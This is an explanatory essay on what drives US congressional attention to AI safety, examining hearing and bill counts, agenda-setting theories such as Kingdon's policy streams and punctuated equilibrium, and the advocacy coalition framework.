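# What drives congressional attention to AI safety: expert warning or organised advocacy

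## What counts as congressional attention to AI safety

AI safety means preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or people losing control of them. The United States Congress paid little attention to it before 2023. Since then, members have held hearings, written bills and letters, and attended private briefings on the subject. This activity has varied greatly over time, and Congress has passed very little law on it.

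There are two competing explanations for this pattern. The first is that legislators respond to expert warnings, meaning public or private statements of danger by people whose standing rests on technical knowledge. The second is that these warnings fail to get legislators' attention until they are backed by organised advocacy, meaning sustained, funded and coordinated effort by groups to influence what government does. Companies, voters and accidents may also matter, perhaps more than either warnings or advocacy.

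Congressional attention is the time and effort Congress gives an issue, visible in hearings, bills, letters, briefings, statements and votes. The agenda is narrower, covering only the issues that lawmakers are seriously considering at a given time. Salience is how prominent and important an issue is to a particular group, such as voters or journalists. An issue can be salient without being on the agenda. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. AI was therefore highly salient to voters, but it may not be on the agenda of the committees that would have to act, and those voters may have been worried about their electricity bills rather than AI safety.

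### How an issue moves through Congress

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100) pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Any single member can introduce a bill. The presiding officers then send it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and whether to call a markup, where the committee amends the bill and votes on it. Most bills get neither. If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the whole chamber will vote on it. In the Senate, a minority can usually still block that vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate.

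A bill's progress depends partly on which committee receives it, as a package from 2026 shows. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if they had filed it whole. They divided it along committee lines instead. The House Science Committee approved its part in July, though none of that part had reached the floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. Some of the difference may be because the catastrophic-risk rules are harder to agree on, but some of it is because a different chair had the bill.

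Bipartisan support does not let a bill bypass congressional leaders. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their joint AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That same week Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed AI bills from three senators, none with a timetable for a vote. Leaders of both parties had responded to earlier proposals with "a shrug", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). After the November elections, some incoming committee leaders also lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

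A warning or lobbying campaign that persuades fifty ordinary members of Congress may produce statements but no hearing, while one that persuades a single committee chair can produce a hearing within weeks. Any account of what drives congressional attention therefore has to specify which members' attention it means.

### The measures and what they miss

Researchers like to count hearings because they are public, dated and take up members' scarce time. But a count doesn't distinguish hearings that involve real deliberation from those that serve as partisan signalling. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset covering 16,130 hearings over 20 years, was created partly to help researchers tell them apart.

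The records are also incomplete. Committees have no duty to publish transcripts, which can take months or years to appear, as Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) found when they gathered records of 32,697 hearings for *CoCoHD*. They could get no transcripts for 2021 and 2022 from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which now holds the catastrophic-risk bill. In those years, during the pandemic, committees prioritised video over text. A search of transcripts for mentions of AI will therefore show a lull in those years that may never have happened.

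The Congressional Research Service's tally *House Full Committee Hearings* leaves out briefings, markups and roundtables. A Senate count on the same rule would miss the AI briefings for senators that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced in June 2023 (Salon, 2023), and the nine AI Insight Forums that a bipartisan group of senators later hosted for outside experts. The tally also shows why a count of AI hearings needs a baseline. The House Agriculture Committee held 39 full-committee hearings in 2015–16, 20 in 2017–18 and 3 in 2019–20. Totals can change that much without farming becoming less important, and the number of AI hearings could likewise rise or fall without any change in the importance of AI.

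Bills are easier to count and take less effort to produce, but counts of them tend to overstate attention at introduction and understate it at enactment. The Secure AI Development Act, which concerns the tracking of AI security and safety incidents, entered the Senate on 21 July 2026, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for it. A count of bills gives it the same weight as a long bill with dozens of cosponsors. Congress often passes small measures by putting them into a few very large bills, especially the annual defence authorisation, and a count of laws records each of those as one. Nearly half of the AI laws that Congress had enacted by May 2025 were provisions inside defence or spending legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

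A few members' offices can send a company or agency a letter with pointed questions within days of an incident, so letters can show early concern that appears in hearings and bills only later, if ever. But no central register of letters exists, offices publicise the ones they want people to notice, and recipients can often reply vaguely without consequence.

Posts and public statements cover more members of Congress than any other measure, but still not most of them. For a database in June 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS looked for statements and bills on AI from every member and found enough to classify 256, fewer than half. When the reporter emailed offices to check the classifications, so many Democratic staff objected to the label "critical" that NOTUS moved about a dozen members out of that group. The database also measures attitudes to AI as a whole, so it can class a member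 as critical because of their views on data centres or job losses even if they have no view about loss of control.

Floor votes are the most demanding form of attention and the clearest, since a roll call puts every member on record. They are also rare, and leaders choose which ones take place. NOTUS cites two results: 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and 99–1 for the Senate's July 2025 decision to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Neither was a vote on protection from catastrophic harm. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September 2026. When a bill gets no vote, the record doesn't show whether the chamber opposed it or its leaders never tested support for it.

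One rough way to weigh these forms of attention is by the time they take. A post takes a staffer a few minutes and a letter perhaps an afternoon. A hearing takes weeks of preparation and a slot that could have gone to another issue, and floor time is the scarcest resource Congress has. A rise in posts without a rise in hearings is evidence that members are interested in AI safety, but not that they give it much priority.

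### Attention to AI and attention to AI safety

Most available counts cover AI in general, which is much broader than AI safety. The web tracker *Hearings* lists 40 committee meetings between March 2025 and May 2026 with AI in the title or in the committee's name. On 29 April 2026 a House subcommittee met on "AI and the Grid", about supplying power to data centres without raising household bills, which counts as attention to AI but not to AI safety. A meeting on 17 December 2025, in which another subcommittee of the same parent committee examined biosecurity "at the Intersection of AI and Biology", counts as both.

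Going by titles, only the biosecurity hearing is plainly about AI safety, though a few others on the list, such as two on chatbots, could fall either way. Some entries have nothing to do with AI. Sessions on the stone slab industry and on adding seats to the Supreme Court are listed because the House Judiciary subcommittee that held them has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. Searching for "safety" would not fix the list, because it would add a March 2026 Senate hearing on AI that "improves safety, productivity, and care", which presents AI as a way to improve safety rather than as a risk.

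Academic work has the same problem. Heonuk Ha, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, used a computer to sort 204 federal AI bills from 2021–24 into topics, and described the results in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). The five topics were technology and innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data governance, and healthcare, with none for AI safety. That is some evidence that few bills dealt with safety, but it is limited because Ha worked from summaries of 50 to 100 words, chose the number of topics and labelled them, and a small subject would tend to be absorbed into larger topics.

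Single sessions also mix the two kinds of attention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings held in 2023–24 under the heading "Oversight of AI", with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Their topics ranged from rules for AI and the perspectives of company insiders to election deepfakes and the future of journalism. All six count as AI hearings, but how many count as AI safety hearings depends on what people said in them. An Associated Press story in Newsday describes a House subcommittee session on the potential of AI that "took a turn toward the existential" as members aired their anxieties. The session also covered worries about pornographic fakes and federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots. It was a roundtable, so a strict count of hearings would leave it out.

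The terms used for the same concern also change over time. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2025 that the federal focus on AI safety under President Biden appeared to be giving way to security concerns under President Trump. A member worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks might have said "safety" in 2023 and "security" in 2025 without changing their mind, and counting only the word "safety" would wrongly suggest that their attention had declined.

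Congress can focus on AI without addressing AI safety. In September 2026, when warnings of a threat to human existence were in the news, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### The record since 2017

A Congress lasts two years. The 115th sat in 2017–18 and the 119th covers 2025–26. The longest data series on Congress and AI come from two reports by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*. The 2026 report counts witnesses at AI-related hearings rather than hearings, so one hearing with ten witnesses counts the same as five hearings with two each.

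| Measure | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI-related hearings | 5 in 2017; 18 in 2022; 131 in 2023; 102 in 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |
| AI-related bills proposed in Congress | 171 in 2023; 221 in 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| Mentions of AI in committee reports | about 74 in 2021–22; 136 in 2023–24 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| AI-related bills that passed | 4 in 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
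| Enacted bills that include the term "artificial intelligence" | fewer than 30 from 2017 to May 2025 | Congressional Research Service |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2023, then stayed high without rising further. The number of bills kept growing and by 2024 was almost three times the 2022 figure. Fewer than 2 per cent of the bills proposed that year passed.

The direction is clear, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Ha counts 204 bills over four years, while Stanford counts 392 for two of those years. Ha evidently counted more narrowly, using criteria from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Stanford's 2025 edition lists 27 US AI laws from 2016 to 2024, but its 2026 edition, after a change of method, lists only 25 from 2016 to 2025. Small differences between counts are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

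The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that "all AI legislative efforts failed" in the 2023–24 Congress, despite the four bills that passed in 2024. The group meant comprehensive legislation, and it was right about that. The Congressional Research Service found that no enacted federal law had created broad authority to regulate AI or banned any use of it.

These yearly series end with 2025, so they omit the bills on advanced AI that members introduced or announced in mid-2026. None of them counts AI safety separately. Stanford sorts witnesses into twelve subject areas, led by general AI governance (113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025) and national security and defence (74), and testimony about catastrophic risk is presumably spread across several. The totals are therefore an upper limit on attention to AI safety, and only reading particular hearings and bills can show how much lower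 the actual level is.

### What it means for attention to depend on a cause

Stanford HAI calls the growth after 2022 "consistent with" the spread of generative AI tools, which are programs such as ChatGPT that produce text and images. That is a fair description, but the timing is consistent with many other causes too. Attention could depend on a cause in at least three ways. The cause is necessary if attention never comes without it, sufficient if attention always follows it, and contributing if it makes attention more likely or greater when everything else stays the same.

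Suppose two Congresses have the same members and the same news, and receive the same warnings about AI from the same scientists. The only difference is that one also has organised advocates around it, who pay staff to visit offices, suggest witnesses and draft bills. If both Congresses hold the same number of hearings on AI safety, advocacy made no difference to that number. If only the one with advocates holds any, the warnings were not sufficient on their own.

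The comparison needs two more Congresses, because advocates might also win attention without expert warnings. Here are the four Congresses, with invented numbers of hearings.

| | No organised advocates | Organised advocates |
|---|---|---|
| No expert warnings | 1 | 2 |
| Expert warnings | 3 | 12 |

One hearing would have happened anyway. Warnings alone add two more, and advocates alone add one. Together they add eleven, so eight of the twelve hearings happened only because both causes were present, and there is no sensible way to divide those eight between them. The answer also depends on how many hearings count as attention. If three are enough, warnings are necessary and sufficient, and advocates are neither. If five are required, each cause is necessary but neither is sufficient. People who disagree about whether experts or advocates drive Congress may therefore agree on every fact and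 differ only on how much activity counts as attention.

We can observe only one of the four Congresses, and in it the causes tend to rise together. Warnings attract donors, who fund groups that collect signatures for more warnings and help reporters find the people who signed. An accident sets off all of these at once. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the weeks before mid-September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and members of both parties put forward safety bills while citing a hacking incident from that summer. Midterm elections were less than two months away. Any one of these other factors would correlate strongly with the bills, but the correlation would show very little about what caused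 them.

Congressional attention also prompts expert warnings and advocacy. Committees invite experts to testify, so some of the most quotable expert warnings exist because Congress was already paying attention. Advocacy groups open offices in Washington when they think members are ready to listen.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of expert warning and organised advocacy in several ways. They can check the order of events, for example by comparing members' posts with the public's over time to see whose interest moved first, though the earlier mover may only have reacted faster to the same news. They can compare AI with other dangers that scientists warned about, with and without organised groups behind them. Or they can run an experiment. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) reports a field experiment in which persuasive narratives influenced state legislators about AI policy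 as effectively as technical information did. Such an experiment controls for other influences, but it measures how a legislator's engagement responds to a message, which is several steps short of a committee chair in Washington giving up a hearing slot.

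## How an issue wins a place on a crowded agenda

A committee chair who gives a hearing slot to AI safety has to take it from another subject. Political scientists have written since the 1950s about how some subjects get those slots and others don't, a process they call agenda-setting. Researchers still take most of their ideas from four theories. These were developed with pollution, transport and nuclear power in mind, but each implies something about what experts can achieve by warning Congress about AI, and what changes when organised groups join in.

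### Widening the conflict

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the oldest of the four, Schattschneider (1957) treated politics as a contest over which conflicts become public. He argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, that only a few become significant, and that the outcome of a conflict depends on who takes part. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the balance changes whatever he does. The winning side therefore tries to keep the quarrel private, while the losing side tries to bring in more people. On this view, lobbying by pressure groups starts when the losers of a private dispute take it to a public authority.

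A safety researcher at an AI company might think a model is too dangerous to release but fail to persuade the managers. If the dispute stays inside the company, Congress has nothing to respond to, but if the researcher takes it to a newspaper or a senator, the managers no longer control who takes part. The researcher has the same knowledge of the model in both cases, so expertise alone can't explain the difference in attention.

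Organised groups can bring in many participants at once, but Schattschneider called organisation "the mobilization of bias", meaning that any way of organising politics brings some conflicts forward and holds others back. Pluralists believed that competing groups represent society fairly well. He replied in his 1960 book that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", a line that Wikisum's *Schattschneider* picks out as the most important. If he was right, the warnings that reach Congress will tend to be the ones that people with money want it to hear.

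He also thought that opponents threaten a cause less than bigger, unrelated conflicts that draw its audience away. Electricity costs may have drawn attention away from AI safety in September 2026.

### Why attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) proposes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" to explain why Americans had suddenly begun to worry about the environment and how long the worry would last. In the first stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but few other people notice. Then a series of dramatic events, or something else, alerts the public, which is both frightened and confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would require and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others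 avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though still more on average than before the cycle began.

Downs listed three features of issues that usually go through the issue-attention cycle. Most people don't suffer from the problem directly, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI safety clearly has the first two. The third is less clear, because the idea of machines escaping human control is dramatic but there is rarely anything to film.

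In Downs's account, expert alarm is not enough to get an issue noticed, since experts are already alarmed in the first stage and nothing happens. The same is true of interest groups, so the account gives little support to the view that advocates get an issue noticed. Organisation seems to matter more at the peak of public interest, because the agencies and programmes that government creates then almost always outlast that interest. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of this by using reorganisations of the federal government as a measure of activity, and found that reorganisation peaked while public concern was at its height or immediately afterwards. On that evidence, advocates who want a new AI safety agency would have a short time in which to get one.

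The number of witnesses at AI hearings stayed high through 2025, so the cycle doesn't yet appear to have reached its fourth stage. But two years may be too short to tell, since the stages have no fixed length.

### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take some problems seriously and neglect others. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He answered with a model of three streams of activity that run largely independently of each other.

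In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. They can be persuaded by statistics, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event, meaning one that is sudden, harmful and widely noticed. In the policy stream, specialists propose solutions and revise them, often for years before any politician asks. A proposal survives if it looks technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must adopt it. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of interest groups and changes in who holds office.

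Sometimes the three streams come together. Kingdon called this a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting chance to join the streams. Policy entrepreneurs do the work of joining them, investing time, money or reputation in pushing an issue or a solution. Kingdon defined these people as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*).

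Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch, so a solution may need to exist before the attention arrives. This puts experts who only warn at a disadvantage. A scientist who tells a senator that AI systems may escape human control has given the senator a problem but no legislation to introduce. An organisation that has already drafted a testing requirement can provide it immediately.

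Kingdon's framework therefore gives experts more influence over which solutions Congress considers than over whether it takes up the problem. Organised groups affect the politics stream directly, and they can pay someone to wait for a policy window. The two roles can overlap, since a scientist who spends years on a bill is also a policy entrepreneur. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, try to specify more precisely who does what by adding networks of experts, backers of particular policy tools, and advocacy coalitions, whose members share beliefs and coordinate over many years.

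Some windows open on schedule, for example when Congress writes a budget or has to renew a law. This may partly explain why so many AI laws have passed inside defence and spending bills. Congress has to pass those bills in some form nearly every year, so an advocate with finished text can plan for them.

### Why attention jumps

Kingdon mostly explains how a particular issue reaches the agenda. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain a pattern across all issues, in which policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) extended the theory to explain how government handles information.

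In quiet periods, a policy subsystem runs each area. The subsystem consists of the people and institutions that regularly deal with that area, such as committee members, agency officials and industry lobbyists. The policy image, which is how outsiders generally understand the policy, protects the subsystem from interference. In the 1950s, Americans associated nuclear power with scientific progress, but by the 1960s they had come to associate it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jones and Baumgartner attribute the change partly to facts and partly to the arguments of nuclear power's opponents.

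People shut out of a subsystem can also go venue shopping, which means looking for another committee or agency more receptive to their image of the issue. Congress offers many venues because committees often dispute jurisdiction. The Obernolte–Trahan draft concerned as many as eight House committees, so its supporters could seek help from any of them, but each committee's chair could also stop part of it.

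In this theory, attention is scarce because information is plentiful. Agencies, universities, think tanks and lobbyists send members of Congress far more than they can use, and another expert report adds to the excess. Members cope by watching a few indicators and ignoring the others, sometimes for decades, even when specialists know that the ignored ones matter. Institutions add further resistance, which Jones and Baumgartner compare to friction. This resistance is much greater to passing a law than to holding a hearing.

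While members of Congress attend to other issues, conditions keep changing and the gap between the problem and existing policy widens. Eventually the signs of the problem become too strong to ignore, or someone interprets them in a new way, and members turn to it all at once. Early in 2002, for example, corporate scandals got members worried about company governance almost simultaneously. Members also watch each other, which can push their response past what the problem warrants.

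An issue can have expert support and congressional attention for years before a major law passes. Throughout the 1940s, presidents urged Congress to expand Social Security, the federal pension system, and advisory commissions agreed. Members introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone, and committees held hearings. But Congress made only minor changes until 1950, when it raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly increased the number of people covered.

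Jones and Baumgartner argue that the threshold for a response depends on how crowded the agenda is and how many people have mobilised, so organised groups can affect it. They allow that expert information could cross the threshold alone if the danger it points to is severe enough. Otherwise, political actors have to take it up and argue about what it means.

### An illustration with invented numbers

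Suppose that scientists' warnings about AI justify two hours of a committee's time each month, but the chair won't displace another subject until the backlog reaches 20 hours. The committee holds no hearings on AI for nine months, then holds 20 hours of them in quick succession in the tenth. A committee that responded in proportion to the warnings would have spent the same 20 hours, two each month. Reporters would probably credit the tenth month's warning for the hearings, although it was no stronger than the first.

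An organised group could strengthen the signal by taking the scientists to members' offices and getting local newspapers to report what they say, so that each month's warnings count for four hours. Or it could lower the threshold to 12 hours by drafting the bill, finding witnesses and recruiting a cosponsor from the other party, which would leave the chair with less work and less risk.

In the example so far, warnings keep their force. But members forget, so the last column of the table assumes that the backlog loses 15 per cent of its force each month before the new warnings arrive.

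| | First hearings if warnings keep their force | First hearings if the backlog fades by 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings alone (2 hours a month, threshold 20) | Month 10 | Never |
| Group strengthens the signal (4 hours, threshold 20) | Month 5 | Month 9 |
| Group lowers the threshold (2 hours, threshold 12) | Month 6 | Month 15 |
| Group does both (4 hours, threshold 12) | Month 3 | Month 4 |

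If warnings keep their force, the group only brings the hearings forward. If they fade, the backlog from warnings alone levels off at just over 13 hours, and the committee acts only with the group's help. Whether Congress needs advocates to act at all depends on how quickly its members forget.

The drawback of lowering the threshold is that the committee then holds 12 hours of hearings instead of 20. Opponents can raise the threshold, and so can a war or a budget crisis that fills the calendar. At a threshold of 30 hours, warnings whose effect does not fade would take 15 months to produce a hearing.

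In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner fed a computer simulation a million random signals, most of them small, and let part of each unanswered signal carry over. Without friction, the responses followed the same bell curve as the signals. With friction, there were more tiny responses and more huge ones, and fewer in between. A new signal in the opposite direction could cancel part of the backlog, so a problem could fade before anyone acted on it.

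### Which AI problems entered the agenda, 2016–2020

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff applied Kingdon's framework to 63 documents on AI that the federal government had published between 2016 and 2020 and had selected as strategically important. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs according to the problems, solutions, events and people they mentioned.

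He predicted that if the government was following a traditional approach to technology, the documents would focus on growth, competition with other countries and expert advice. If it had adopted what he called a transformative approach, they would focus on social and ethical harms and give the public a larger role.

The results mostly fitted the traditional approach. Ethics appeared in 57 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The problem the documents cited most often was the need to realise AI's benefits. Five transformative problems, among them bias, inequality and human rights, together made up about 16 per cent of mentions of problems. Nearly 96 per cent of the events the documents cited were traditional ones, such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. Scandals over wrongful arrests and crashes of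 self-driving cars hardly appeared.

AI safety issues fall into several of Schiff's categories. He classed misuse by hostile actors as a traditional problem, safety as a mixed one, and value alignment (roughly, making AI systems act on human values) as transformative. When officials did write about safety, they often connected it to economic or strategic goals rather than to people who might get hurt. An advocate reading this in 2020 might have concluded that talking about foreign adversaries was the way to interest the government in dangerous AI.

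Officials relied heavily on experts when proposing solutions, often specifying which experts, in what roles and by what date, while plans to involve the public were much vaguer. Yet Schiff found hardly any trace of the widely reported warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The government apparently wanted experts to help it build AI and took little notice of famous people who said it was dangerous. This is weak evidence against the view that officials listen when experts warn, because neither man was an AI researcher and the study ends before the warnings that many AI researchers signed in 2023.

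Schiff also did all the labelling himself, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have agreed. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, and he didn't analyse hearings or lobbying. The study therefore shows what officials were willing to put in writing, but it is only indirect evidence of what members of Congress were thinking about.

### Do these theories explain too much?

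Kingdon's framework is hard to learn from because it can account for every outcome. A researcher can say that a window opened if an issue reaches the agenda, and that the window stayed shut or the entrepreneurs lacked skill if it doesn't. The idea of a threshold that signals must pass before Congress responds has the same weakness. Nobody can see the threshold directly, so we infer that a signal passed it from Congress's response, and then use the threshold to explain that response.

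Schiff wrote down two predictions, and the documents could have supported either one. But both were consistent with Kingdon's framework, so the study tested which approach the government had taken, not the framework itself. Afterwards he suggested that ethical proposals had failed because officials doubted that they were workable or found them too radical, and that unskilled policy entrepreneurs might also be to blame. He presented these explanations as provisional, which seems right.

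The objection would not have troubled Schattschneider, who said at the outset that a point of view "is not something that can be proved" and is worth adopting if it reveals something we couldn't see before. That is a reasonable defence of a way of looking at politics, but if we accept it, we can't use the theory to decide whether experts or advocates drive congressional attention.

Jones and Baumgartner accept that anyone who knows the history can tell a plausible story about any single change in policy. They don't claim to predict when the next big change will come, only the overall pattern of changes. They looked at yearly changes in about 60 categories of federal spending since the Second World War. Many were small, between a 4 per cent cut and a 12 per cent rise, but 75 were increases of more than 130 per cent, and moderate changes were unusual. Steady adjustment would have produced a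 bell curve, which would have contradicted their theory, but the data fit it. Other researchers found the same shape in British national budgets, Danish local budgets and the budgets of Texas school districts.

The theory also implies that the pattern should be more extreme where friction is greater. The number of hearings should change less abruptly than the number of laws, and budgets should change most abruptly of all. For AI safety, hearings would respond fairly readily to new warnings, while legislation would stall for a long time and then advance suddenly. Hearings since 2023 have roughly fit this prediction, but the sudden advance in legislation hasn't happened, and the theory doesn't specify when it should.

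Passing this test doesn't show who causes the jumps. Friction can produce the pattern, but so can politicians copying each other or budget officials considering options one by one until one meets their constraints. Either an expert's report or a lobbying campaign could start any of these processes.

A stricter test for AI would have to start before the next policy window opens. Researchers could record which safety bills already exist, which groups have staff working on them and how full the relevant committees' calendars are, then forecast which committees will act after the next serious incident. If committees with no prepared bill and no organised group around them responded just as quickly as the others, that would cast serious doubt on Kingdon's account. Researchers can run a similar test on older cases such as climate change if they identify the policy entrepreneurs and ready-made solutions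 from records of the time rather than from knowing who won.

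## Advocacy coalitions, and whether AI policy has them

Kingdon and the other theorists of agenda-setting explain how an issue gets noticed, but they say less about lasting alliances among the people who promote it. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith put those alliances at the centre of the advocacy coalition framework. They developed it in the 1980s to explain long disputes over issues such as energy and pollution, in which people have conflicting goals and disagree about technical facts. By 2007 researchers had applied the framework in at least 88 case studies, according to Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*.

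### Subsystems and their members

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assumed that modern policy is too complicated for generalists to have much influence, so specialists in a policy subsystem do most of the policymaking. Each subsystem covers one topic in one territory, such as water policy in California. Besides legislators, officials and lobbyists, its members include researchers, journalists and judges who regularly try to shape the policy.

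Sabatier and Weible advise setting the boundaries between subsystems by looking at the institutions that people have to deal with. They treat American car pollution as separate from air pollution in general because it has its own title in the Clean Air Act, large specialised offices in federal and Californian agencies, and its own researchers and interest groups. AI safety in Washington has its own researchers and interest groups, and a small federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But AI safety has no regulator or major federal statute, so it is at best a partly formed subsystem.

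### Three layers of belief

Deep core beliefs are the most general. They concern human nature, the relative importance of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper roles of governments and markets. People mostly form them in childhood and rarely change them. One that matters for AI is that government should stop a company from putting the public at serious risk even before anyone has been hurt.

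Policy core beliefs apply such convictions to a whole subsystem. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts and who should decide. Many AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that developers should not be the only judges of whether a system is safe. Some opponents believe that China overtaking the United States is the greater danger and that regulation would make this more likely.

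Secondary beliefs concern details. In AI policy these include whether a safety law should apply above a certain amount of training computation or above a certain company revenue, and how many days a company should have to report an incident.

People's deep core beliefs don't fully determine their policy core beliefs. Conservatives generally prefer markets, but some accept that markets fail to prevent water pollution and support much more regulation there than elsewhere. A senator who generally dislikes regulation could make the same exception for advanced AI. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in the policy core, so a lobbyist who accepts a shorter reporting deadline may still hold the same view on whether AI is dangerous.

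### Coordination, resources and the devil shift

People who share policy core beliefs form an advocacy coalition only if they also coordinate their actions to a nontrivial degree. Coordination can be strong, as when groups agree on a plan and carry it out together, or weak, as when they watch what their allies do and adjust. Weak coordination takes little effort, which is one reason coalitions can survive even though each member is tempted to leave the work to the others.

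Edella Schlager, a political scientist, objected in 1995 that people can share beliefs without working together. Christopher Weible later surveyed people involved in disputes over marine reserves in California about which organisations they sought to coordinate with. Their answers fell into clusters that matched their policy core beliefs, and shared beliefs predicted coordination better than perceptions of power did. The coalition against the reserves consisted mainly of commercial and recreational fishers, two groups that disagreed about the causes of the problem and coordinated differently as a result.

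Coalition members tend to think their opponents are more malicious and more powerful than they are, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith called the devil shift. They attributed it to people interpreting new information in light of what they already believe and remembering defeats better than victories. A safety advocate might remember every bill that company lobbyists stopped and conclude that the companies control Congress, while a company lobbyist might remember every hostile hearing and conclude that a small network of alarmists controls it. These fears make joining allies seem more urgent and talking to opponents seem less worthwhile. But they only count as a devil shift if they exaggerate the opponent's power, which is hard to measure.

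Sabatier and Weible list six resources that coalitions compete for: formal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. Formal authority is on the list because, in their framework, officials and legislators can be coalition members. A senator who works with a safety group to plan a hearing on catastrophic risk would be a member of the group's coalition, not just a target of its lobbying. This makes it harder to measure how much advocates influence Congress, because a coalition may include some of the people who schedule hearings.

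### Four paths to policy change

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally argued that, because policy core beliefs are stable, major policy change required a shock from outside the subsystem. The 1979 revolution in Iran, for example, affected American car pollution policy through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Such shocks matter mainly because they move resources from one coalition to another. President Trump's return to office in January 2025 did this in AI policy by giving formal authority to people who wanted fewer rules.

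Sabatier and Weible added shocks that start inside the subsystem, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill. These make members of the dominant coalition doubt their beliefs, because their policies failed, while their opponents feel vindicated. A disaster caused by an AI system that its developer had tested and approved would be such a shock.

Learning is a slower path that may take ten years or more and mostly changes secondary beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, list conditions that help opponents learn from each other, including moderate conflict, a prestigious forum run by professional norms, and a problem with accepted data and theory. Researchers have no accepted way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so expert evidence will probably strengthen each side's views more often than it changes them. It may still influence policy brokers, whose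 main concern is to limit conflict and find a reasonable solution. If a committee chair is a broker, an expert could have a large influence without changing any opponent's mind.

Finally, coalitions can negotiate. They are most likely to do so in a "hurting stalemate", when every side finds the status quo unacceptable and has nowhere better to take its case. Opposing sides in the dispute over development around Lake Tahoe reached an agreement in the 1980s after decades of fighting. In AI policy, companies dislike having to follow different laws in different states, and safety advocates dislike having no federal law. But the advocates can still go to state legislatures and the companies can still block federal bills, so neither is forced to bargain.

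None of these paths is enough by itself. Weible and Nohrstedt write that a coalition has to exploit the opportunity, and that there is little theory about how coalitions do this.

### A theory of decades applied to bursts

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith wanted to explain how beliefs and policy change over a decade or more. They treat attention mostly as a by-product of shocks, so their framework should explain the direction of AI policy better than the timing of hearings.

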